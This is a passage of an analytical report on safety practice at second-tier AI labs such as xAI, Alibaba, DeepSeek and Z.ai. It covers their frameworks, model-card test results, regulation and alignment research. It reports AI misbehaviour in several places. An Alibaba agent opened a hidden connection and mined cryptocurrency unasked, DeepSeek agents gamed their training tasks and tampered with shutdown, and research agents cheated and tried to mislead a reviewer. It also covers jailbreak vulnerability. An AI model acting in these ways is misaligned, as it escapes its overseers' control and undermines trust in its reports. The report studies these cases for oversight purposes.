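| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver (2024 version) | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
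| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Magic, Naver and Cohere took the bottom three places, but G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. G42 ranked above those two because of its governance score. It averages 20 per cent on the other three areas, while Meta and Google DeepMind each average 23. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework and based the scoring criteria on its own earlier work. Because G42 had advice from people with firm views on what a good framework contains, its high score is weak evidence that a small developer would do as well alone.

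The benchmark behind these low scores is an ideal taken from industries with decades of practice, and a company that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score only 54 per cent. Cohere's 8 per cent measures how much it committed to in writing, not how safe its models are.

The scores also don't measure the quality of a promise or whether the company keeps it. Naver scored 90 per cent for how often it would evaluate its models, although it hadn't named a suitable test. It also scored 90 per cent for board oversight, the same as OpenAI, based on a sentence or two about the board's role.

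Stelling and colleagues count Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the frontier. Companies outside that group had the best answer on 16 of the 65 criteria. Some of these answers may be good ideas that the leaders should copy. Stelling and colleagues suggest another explanation, that companies can more easily make ambitious promises when they are under less pressure to implement them. Longer frameworks don't solve this problem by themselves. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute judged that even the leaders' updated frameworks had "weak teeth".

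### What it costs to write a framework and to follow it

Naver's first framework is nine pages long and Cohere's is 19. If three people, each earning $200,000 a year, spent two months on such a document, it would cost $100,000. The hypothetical test programme with 15 specialists would cost $5 million a year, 50 times as much.

The three companies' commitments carried very different costs. Cohere mostly promised what its business customers already demand, such as security audits and penetration tests, so its framework probably added little to its costs. Naver's first framework implied four rounds of evaluation a year, using tests that Naver had yet to choose or build. G42 promised the most. Stelling and colleagues report that its governance board is to receive detailed test results at least every six months, in addition to the yearly external audit. If one of its models needs the second deployment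 level, G42 must also pay for real-time monitoring.

Lack of money therefore can't explain why six signatories had published nothing 19 months after Seoul. The consequences of publishing might, because a precise promise gives outsiders something to check. It can also lead to a fine in California, where SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Most small labs fall outside that law, but any company that expects to grow large enough to be covered has a reason to keep its promises vague.

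## xAI and Alibaba: weak records without a shortage of money

xAI and Alibaba both trail the leading labs, and both belong to groups that could easily pay for a large test programme. If a shortage of money were the main reason for thin safety work, they should do clearly more than Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral. xAI has published a safety framework and fairly detailed test results, but it has also had some of the worst public safety failures of any AI developer. Alibaba has had fewer failures but has published no framework.

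### Behind the leaders, but not poor

xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, and SpaceX bought it a month later in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*. The January round alone was more than 40 times what Z.ai spent on research and development in all of 2025. The company now also trades as SpaceXAI. Grok 4.5, in July, was its first model since it went public and acquired the coding start-up Cursor, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

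xAI trails by less than most second-tier labs. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) gives the August model 61 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below Anthropic's Fable 5. The gap is wider on long tasks. In a test of multi-hour work at the command line, the next model scored 38.0 per cent and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 57.9, by the company's own figures in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). Grok 4.7 did beat Fable 5.1 on electrical engineering.

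Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Much of that money serves cloud customers, but the yearly average is about 40 times Z.ai's research budget. Rai (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months and over 300,000 derivatives, so a flaw in a Qwen model can spread widely.

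The best of them, Qwen3.8-Max, entered a public web development ranking in fourth place in August, with 1,667 points against 1,686 for Claude Opus 5, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The ranking is based on votes in blind comparisons, and a 19-point gap means voters would prefer Opus 5 about 53 per cent of the time. The votes cover only web pages, though, and Alibaba could be further behind on harder work.

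### xAI's framework before and after June 2026

The framework that xAI (2025) updated on 30 December contained two numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its rate of lying had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The second limit, a dishonesty rate of 50 per cent, was very lenient. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 49 per cent for that model in its reasoning mode, so the model passed.

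The Future of Life Institute's expert panel objected that xAI's framework had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision. The framework named no one with the authority to stop a model and set up no body to advise, audit or oversee, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI also left itself room to release a model despite a breach by writing that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark identified.

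Four weeks after the panel stopped collecting evidence, xAI replaced the document. In the new version, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety. The document now covers the same four risks as the EU's Code of Practice.

The promise addresses part of the panel's criticism, but the new text has no numerical limits, named benchmarks or named decision-maker. If a future Grok answered 6 per cent of the restricted questions, anyone could have pointed out that this was over the limit in the December version. xAI can call the same result acceptable under the June version, and outsiders have no limit to compare it with.

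xAI also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and says it "may" run smaller evaluations when it updates a model. It launched Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 within 75 days of one another, so a yearly assessment could miss several models.

### What xAI tests

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has 11 pages on safety and 21 on capabilities such as coding and office work. The safety pages cover a wider range of risks than Moonshot or Mistral covered at their launches.

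| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known software flaws, safeguards off | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| Virology Capabilities Test: fixing failed lab work, safeguards off | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Compliance with risky hacking requests, safeguards on | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Compliance under standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Compliance on StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden requests | 1.5% | 3.9% |
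| Dishonesty on a modified version of MASK | 0.67% | 1.90% |

The company measured ability and refusal separately, which is good practice. It also gave outside evaluators a version without restrictions and says they confirmed its cyber results, though it doesn't name the evaluators.

Two of the safety scores got worse, from a low base. The new dishonesty rates are far below Grok 4.1's 49 per cent, but they can't be compared with it because the company no longer counts obvious role-play as lying.

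The biology result is the most troubling. SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 is below its framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, which is knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. But the June version of the framework, which the company refers to, contains no such thresholds. When Götting and colleagues built the virology test in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent. Grok 4.6 scored three times that, although the company may have run the test differently. A high score doesn't prove the model could help someone make a weapon, but readers need to know what score would have counted as too high.

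The panel had also complained that xAI published no data on whether its models could speed up AI research. The leading labs treat this ability as a possible danger, because a model that improves its successors could make progress too fast to control. xAI has since published the data, but as a selling point. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) lists AI research among the uses the company wants to enable, and an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours making its own code run faster. It tried 297 changes, and three of them are now used in serving live traffic, improving two measures of speed by 1.5 and 3.1 per cent. The gains are small, but the June framework doesn't list this ability among its main risks, so a much larger gain might not trigger a review.

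Outsiders have judged xAI's models more harshly than xAI has. Microsoft says on *Grok 4.20 Reasoning*, its page offering the model to cloud customers, that its evaluations found Grok 4.20 less safe than other models it had tested and offered. Microsoft earns money when customers use the model, so it had little reason to exaggerate. SpaceXAI says that Grok 4.7, released in September, has an entirely new set of safeguards and lets through 3.3 per cent of risky cyber requests on HackerBench, the company's own test.

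### Grok's failures and the safety team

In May 2025, references to "white genocide" in South Africa appeared in Grok's replies to unrelated questions on X, Elon Musk's social network. Like Grok's other most visible failures, this had little to do with weapons or hacking. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It promised to publish its prompts, check changes to them and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

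Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic abuse. xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed a code update that was live for about 16 hours and made Grok imitate extremist posts. The day after the abuse, xAI launched Grok 4. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) noted a week after the launch that xAI said it had tested the model but still hadn't published any results.

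The worst episode began in late December 2025, when people used Grok on X to edit photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January X limited image generation in public replies to paying users, and five days later it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

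In the framework it updated on 30 December, xAI presented Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because staff could watch its public replies and respond quickly. The company took at least ten more days to limit a problem that anyone could see on the site.

The American nonprofit Common Sense Media tested Grok's app, website and X account. On 22 January, its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised poor age checks and content moderation failures.

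According to Grok 4.6's card, the model complied with none of the test requests for sexual material involving children. That is reassuring about its text, but Grok 4.6 doesn't produce images, so the test didn't cover the tool that caused the harm.

xAI seems to have had very few people working on safety. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that the safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. CNN had reported in January that three people who had worked on safety, including the head of product safety, had recently left. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page says the company is actively hiring safety researchers but gives no number, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Even at $1 million a year each, 20 researchers would cost a thousandth of what xAI raised in January.

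These failures explain much of xAI's fall in the institute's index. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that xAI came fourth of eight companies in December 2025, just behind the three leaders. By July 2026 it was seventh of nine, and Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba had all overtaken it. The panel cited the sexualised images when it gave xAI a failing grade on current harms. xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, which it had answered the year before and which takes someone a few days to complete.

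### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the main American law on frontier safety. According to the AI news site TensorFeed, it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same computing threshold as in South Korea. Its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts towards that total, so SpaceX's revenue puts xAI well over the threshold, while Z.ai, with revenue of $105 million in 2025, would have been well under it.

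A large developer must do several things:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish test summaries by the time it deploys a model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains;
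- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

Under the statute's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, letting others copy or modify a model counts as deployment, so publishing weights triggers the same duties as selling access. Giving a model to evaluators doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can arrange outside tests without triggering those duties.

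xAI's record on the second duty is uneven, judging by the dates on its model cards. They include xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from before the law, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | First public release | Date of model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | none |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 days |
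| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | none |

If Grok 4.5 is above the computing threshold in California law, and xAI published no other report at launch, its report was six days late. The report for the Grok 4.20 beta may have been even later. xAI could have released earlier versions of these documents, so the dates give the state a reason to ask questions but don't prove a violation.

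SB 53 defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The sexualised images hurt far more than 50 people, but did not cause death or serious injury in the law's sense, so SB 53 offered little protection against xAI's most serious actual harm. The law also creates no new liability for harm, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out, so victims have to rely on other laws.

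New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it has the same two size limits and requires the same kind of test summaries, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. For xAI, the shorter deadline is likely to be the main change.

Alibaba is far above the revenue limit but probably below the computing one. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) gives the full name of Qwen3.8-Max's weights, which indicates 95 billion active parameters. By the formula used for Mistral's models, Alibaba would have needed about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, almost five times what it used for Qwen3. With the same amount of data as Qwen3, the model would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the European threshold. The American limits, which are meant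 to exempt small developers, can also exempt a very rich one that trains efficiently.

### Alibaba's two teams

Alibaba divides safety work between the Qwen team, which trains the models, and the group's security team, which protects its services. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers, describes an incident that shows why the security team is useful. During training, an experimental agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. The model team learned of it from an Alibaba Cloud firewall alarm.

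The researchers published the episode and added safety training. This is probably the episode that the Future of Life Institute's panel described as "agentic behaviors without permission", and the panel credited Alibaba with handling it properly. An infrastructure team that already watches for intruders can catch a misbehaving model at little extra cost, but a start-up that rents its servers may not have such a team.

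In September 2025, the Qwen team also released Qwen3Guard, a free family of filters that sort text in 119 languages into safe, controversial and unsafe. One version checks an answer while the model is still generating it, so a service can cut it off partway through. The controversial category lets a children's app block more than a research tool would. The smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters and takes little compute to run, but as with Mistral's filter, anyone who downloads a Qwen model can run it without the filter.

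The panel found Alibaba's results on public safety benchmarks stronger than it had expected, and praised the company for disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies. But it found no published evaluation of whether Qwen 3.5 Max, the flagship at the time, could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Alibaba has also published no framework, so outsiders don't know what either team would do if a model turned out dangerous, or which team could stop a release. The panel called leaving such questions to government guidance "complete passivity".

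### Alibaba's open and closed releases

Alibaba built its reputation on open weights, but in spring 2026 it began to keep its best models closed. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, counted three closed models within three days around the start of April. Qwen3.7-Max followed. The company still published smaller models such as Qwen3.6-27B, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, and it started charging for its coding tool around the same time.

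In August Alibaba reversed course and published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Forkast reports that the licence restricts companies that have more than $50 million in revenue and sell access to models or coding assistants. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its 'open' AI model* had described a plan to make the largest commercial users negotiate a paid agreement.

Both changes look commercially motivated, though the closed releases let Alibaba keep its filters and account monitoring. It gave up those protections for its strongest model in the same month that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The licence, like Z.ai's, places conditions on large companies but does nothing to prevent criminal misuse.

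### A comparison from January 2026

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tests to models from xAI, Alibaba, OpenAI and Google. It covers six models, two of which generate images. The tests combine standard safety questions, deliberate attacks, prompts in several languages and checks of compliance with regulations.

GPT-5.2 did consistently well. The others, including Qwen3-VL and Grok 4.1 Fast, scored well in some areas and poorly in others. But all six models were highly vulnerable to deliberate attacks, and worst-case safety rates fell below 6 per cent. OpenAI's and Google's much larger safety programmes had not solved this problem, so more money alone would probably not have solved it for xAI or Alibaba.

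The study is less useful as a guide to today's models. Since January, xAI has released Grok 4.20, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and Alibaba has gone from Qwen3-VL to Qwen3.8-Max, which also handles images. SpaceXAI's jailbreak results for Grok 4.6 are far better than that worst case, but the company chose which attacks to test. Only a new comparison with shared tests could show how much safety has improved.

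### Failures that money would not have prevented

xAI could have avoided most of its failures cheaply. A second person can review a change to a system prompt in an hour. Publishing a finished model card on the day of release costs nothing extra, and neither does naming the person who can stop a launch. Blocking requests to undress people in photographs would have cost some engineering time and some users. Alibaba could write a framework for about the $100,000 that such a document might cost a small lab.

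Money matters for trials that measure whether a model helps people do dangerous laboratory work. But the institute found that none of the nine companies, including the richest, had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute assessed.

Musk's views explain xAI's conduct only in part. Unlike Mistral's chief executive, he has long said that AI could be catastrophic, and he supported SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. The panel noted the gap between his statements and the company's actions. xAI's documents suggest that a narrower reason is its aversion to unnecessary refusals. The company repeatedly promises not to obstruct legitimate users, and a company that treats such refusals as a serious fault will tend to add restrictions only after something has gone wrong.

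Pressure to release quickly fits the evidence better than a shortage of money. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts, and in summer 2026 it released a new model every five or six weeks. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Kulp that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to rush out products before competitors do. Having money doesn't remove that incentive. Grok 4.8 has taken longer, but EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) attributes this partly to a rewrite of xAI's software and doesn't report safety as a reason.

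Differences in regulation best explain what the two companies publish. xAI updated its framework two days before California's SB 53 took effect and replaced it 33 days before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act. The update quotes the Californian definition of catastrophe, and the replacement uses terms from the European Code. China requires no such document, and Alibaba hasn't written one. But rules about documents didn't make xAI careful with its image tool, which it restricted only after a public outcry.

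## How much alignment research these labs publish

No law requires labs to publish alignment research, so what a lab publishes is a fair sign of what it chooses to work on. The best count by company, in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, covers work from 2023 to 31 May 2026 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. It includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), methods for supervising AI systems, and dangerous-capability evaluations, but excludes model cards, papers on hallucination, and research aimed mainly at capability.

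| Safety publications, as counted by the institute | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

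The three leading labs published 114 of the 127 papers. The figures for the trailing labs are probably less complete. The list began as a project of Zach Stein-Perlman's site AI Lab Watch, and the institute's staff later added Alibaba and the four labs with no papers. They may have missed papers in Chinese, or work that lab employees published with a university. The index doesn't cover Moonshot, Cohere, Naver or G42.

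A wider definition gives much larger numbers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 255 "safety and reliability" papers from companies (20 per cent of their papers on generative AI) and 438 from universities (14 per cent) between January 2020 and March 2025. Its categories include policy and risks after deployment as well as alignment and testing. Most of the safety work that the trailing labs have released is on filters and refusals, and some of it would count under a definition like this.

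### Filters and control

A lab can be good at one kind of safety research and neglect another. Research on refusals and filters is about whether a model will help users do harm, while research on deception, oversight and loss of control is about whether the model itself does what people intend when they can't check every step.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Mistral's Shieldstral are filters, and the safety tests in DeepSeek's R1 paper measured whether the model gave harmful answers. Z.ai told the institute that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff working on jailbreak prevention, classifiers and other protections for its products. Those staff are a little over 1 per cent of its employees. Labs do this work partly because customers and Chinese regulators ask for it.

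The labs have published less on control, but some work has begun to appear. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) describes a September paper by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, on how to stop a model from taking shortcuts while it learns. DeepSeek found that its agents were already exploiting loopholes in their training tasks instead of solving them as intended. The paper came out after the institute's cutoff, so the zero in the table is out of date if the paper meets the institute's definition. Alibaba's account of its cryptocurrency-mining agent is also about control, although the researchers reported it in a paper on training agents.

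Z.ai's main publication in this area is about risk management rather than alignment research in the strict sense. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) covers what a developer should do differently if it can't monitor or withdraw a model after release. Its eight contributors, five from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai, started with an existing framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and adapted the rules that assume the developer keeps control so that they work for open weights. They set the margin of safety based on where people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. They conclude that a lab planning to publish weights should act at a lower level of dangerous capability than a lab selling access.

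They left loss of control out of their list of risks, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Their own text contains reasons to doubt this. They note that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally erode a model's safety training, and that a correction works only if the companies using the model choose to install it. Both points apply to faults such as the shutdown tampering that testers found in DeepSeek's models.

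The institute's survey also shows that a count of papers can miss a lot of oversight work. Z.ai said it keeps records of all internal use of its models for at least 30 days, analyses them for unexpected actions by the AI, and monitors suspicious outputs live. It also said its rules for internal use cover scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people in charge of it. Z.ai has published no research on this work. If its answers are accurate, Z.ai does more about control than its count of zero suggests, but outsiders have only the company's own account.

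### Models for other people to study

Leading labs also pay for safety research elsewhere. Google DeepMind's fund gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which UK AISI created to fund independent research. Anthropic pays and mentors outside researchers for four months at a time. The institute found no grants or mentoring programmes at xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

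However, all of these labs except xAI got credit for publishing weights, which let outside researchers study a model's internal activity and retrain it. DeepSeek also releases checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, which researchers can use to find when a behaviour first appeared.

Alignment teams at other labs make heavy use of second-tier labs' models. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, researchers used a small Qwen model as the test subject for three of the ten problems and ran larger experiments on models from Alibaba and Z.ai. The second-tier labs have therefore contributed to alignment research beyond their own papers, though probably as a by-product of releasing models for commercial reasons.

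### Research in the same countries

Chinese labs publish little safety research, though others in China publish a lot. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports an average of nearly 15 a month in the six months before May 2024. Concordia's count includes work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on whether models seek power. The April 2026 count exceeds the institute's total for Anthropic over more than three years, but it covers a whole country, and Concordia may count more generously.

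Part of this growth is worldwide. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that safety papers at the AI conferences and other venues it covers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers. The institute found nothing from DeepSeek or Z.ai in that period.

Most of the Chinese research groups are at universities. An important exception is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institution that mainly exists to support the country's AI industry, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers cyberattacks, manipulation, strategic deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control. One set of tests checks whether agents get worse as they add to their own memory and tools, which a test of a freshly started model can't detect. Concordia ran the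 biological and chemical tests for the 2025 edition.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents another set of frontier-risk tests, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yi Zeng, a co-author, also sat on the panel that graded the labs for the Future of Life Institute. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that CAICT, the state research institute, has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. Fangcun AI also tests Chinese models.

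These groups mostly study models after release, and their findings don't automatically change what labs do. Concordia AI's monitoring of frontier models found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to a May 2026 headline in its *AI Safety in China*. One would expect this if developers put most of their effort into filters and refusals.

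The labs outside China, including Cohere and Mistral, can also read public research from their own countries or regions for free. Canada and South Korea both launched government AI safety institutes in November 2024, and the EU has its AI Office. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and the Quebec research institute Mila, chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose advisers include nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

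### Research by AI agents

If a lab is short of specialists, AI may be able to do some of their work. The best evidence so far is an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of fixing ten faults in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), compliance with jailbreaks, power-seeking and reward hacking.

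Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

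share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five tests, which lowers the score of a fix that works on only some of them. Closing 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests gives an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

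The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top-scoring methods beat the original model on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the humans.

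Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans submitted an idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. Anthropic also sells the model the agents used.

An agent still cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. Five agents for 48 hours come to $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. If each agent also used a rented GPU the whole time, at an assumed $4 an hour, the total would be $1,920 per fault, or about $19,000 for all ten. Any of the second-tier labs could pay that, though it excludes the cost of checking and scoring the methods.

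Frontier models, however, cost much more to retrain than small ones. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by testing larger models, running 12 agents for a week on Z.ai's GLM-4-32B and another 12 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Both groups reduced all ten faults together. At $4 an hour per agent, running 12 agents for a week costs about $8,000, excluding GPUs. But Kimi K3 has 39 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B, so each attempt would cost far more and a lab could afford fewer of them.

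Another experiment is closer to a lab's real situation because it used an unfinished frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten faults.

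The study doesn't show that agents can find a fault nobody has thought to measure. Agents need a score to optimize, and a reliable score is hardest to get for the problems that worry alignment researchers most, such as a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. The researchers also didn't check whether the fixes survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how Z.ai and Moonshot trained their latest models. All the agents were Claude models, so a lab that wanted to use Kimi or GLM would have to test them itself.

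Agents also need supervision. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, but a small team in a hurry might not check as carefully.

### Whether a lab needs its own team

The case against an in-house alignment team is stronger than it was a year ago. Critics of the race argument point out that follower labs can copy published safety methods, and increasingly these labs can also copy agents that do the research. Chen and colleagues published their code. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also comes with code, for an agent that reduces faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. So does *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues),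 whose agents study how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* mentions a large Chinese technology company that has an agent read American discussions of AI safety every day and write a report. A lab with few specialists may achieve more by following the field closely than by adding a handful of papers to it.

Publishing a lot of research doesn't guarantee that a lab is well prepared for extreme risks. The three leading labs published 114 papers, but the institute's panel graded their readiness D+, D+ and D.

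The main counterargument is that outsiders lack the necessary access. They usually get a model when everyone else does, too late to affect its release. Some problems also appear only during training. Outsiders could not have caught DeepSeek's agents exploiting their tasks or Alibaba's agent mining cryptocurrency, because they had no access to the training runs. Someone inside the lab has to look at the records, recognise the problem and persuade colleagues to change the training before release.

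Copied methods also need testing on each new model. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one fault can make another worse, so a lab can't apply a series of published fixes without checking the results. A person has to choose the tests, check whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and notice when a better score doesn't mean better behaviour. AI agents can do much of the other work.

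A second-tier lab can therefore manage without a team that invents and publishes new alignment methods, as long as it has people who understand the existing ones and can use them on unreleased models. Z.ai's Safety Center is large enough to start doing this, but its stated job is the immediate safety of products. Research published elsewhere won't help a lab much if nobody there is responsible for whether the next model will deceive its users or resist being shut down.

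## What the cases show about money and competition

xAI and Alibaba have more money than the other second-tier developers, but their documented safety work doesn't stand out, which suggests that money doesn't decide how much safety work a lab does. In the table below, dashes mark gaps in the evidence, mostly for Cohere, Naver and G42, which neither of the two broad surveys of AI companies covers. The research column gives the Future of Life Institute's count of safety papers from 2023 to May 2026.

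| Developer | Safety framework | Safety tests published at launch | Outside tests | Research | Release decisions | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | None of its own | None for GLM-5.2; three cyber tests for GLM-5.3 | American, British and Japanese governments; Irregular | 0 | Held back GLM-5.3 weights for 14 days, citing safety | $1.8 billion annualised revenue |
| DeepSeek | Online for about a day, then removed | None for R1, V3.1 or V4 | CAISI, Fangcun, Concordia | 0 | No known delay for safety | $0.5–1 billion annualised revenue |
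| Moonshot | None known | None for K3; one hacking test for K3.1 Pro | CAISI, UK AISI, Irregular | – | Cut security data from K3.1 Pro's training | $1.0 billion annualised revenue |
| Mistral | None published | No weapons or cyber tests for Large 3; refusals and cyber for Large 4 | Partners and state authorities; public benchmarks | 0 | Published Large 4 weights after a 23-day preview | Raised €1.7 billion in 2025 |
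| Cohere | 2025, without catastrophic risks | – | – | – | Some weights, for non-commercial use | – |
| Naver | 2024, replaced in 2026 | – | – | – | Reviewed its AI Tab under the new rules | Large group |
| G42 | 2025, with capability thresholds | – | – | – | Open weights only at the lowest security level | Large group |
| xAI | Rewritten in 2026 without numerical limits | Wide range, sometimes weeks late | Unnamed evaluators; Microsoft | 0 | Three models in 75 days | Raised $20 billion in January 2026 |
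| Alibaba | None | No weapons or cyber tests for Qwen 3.5 Max | Public benchmarks | 4 | Closed its best models in spring, published weights again in August | $53 billion over three years for cloud and AI |

DeepSeek's finances are changing quickly. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that the company was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with Tencent's backing. That is about 19 times Z.ai's annual research and development spending.

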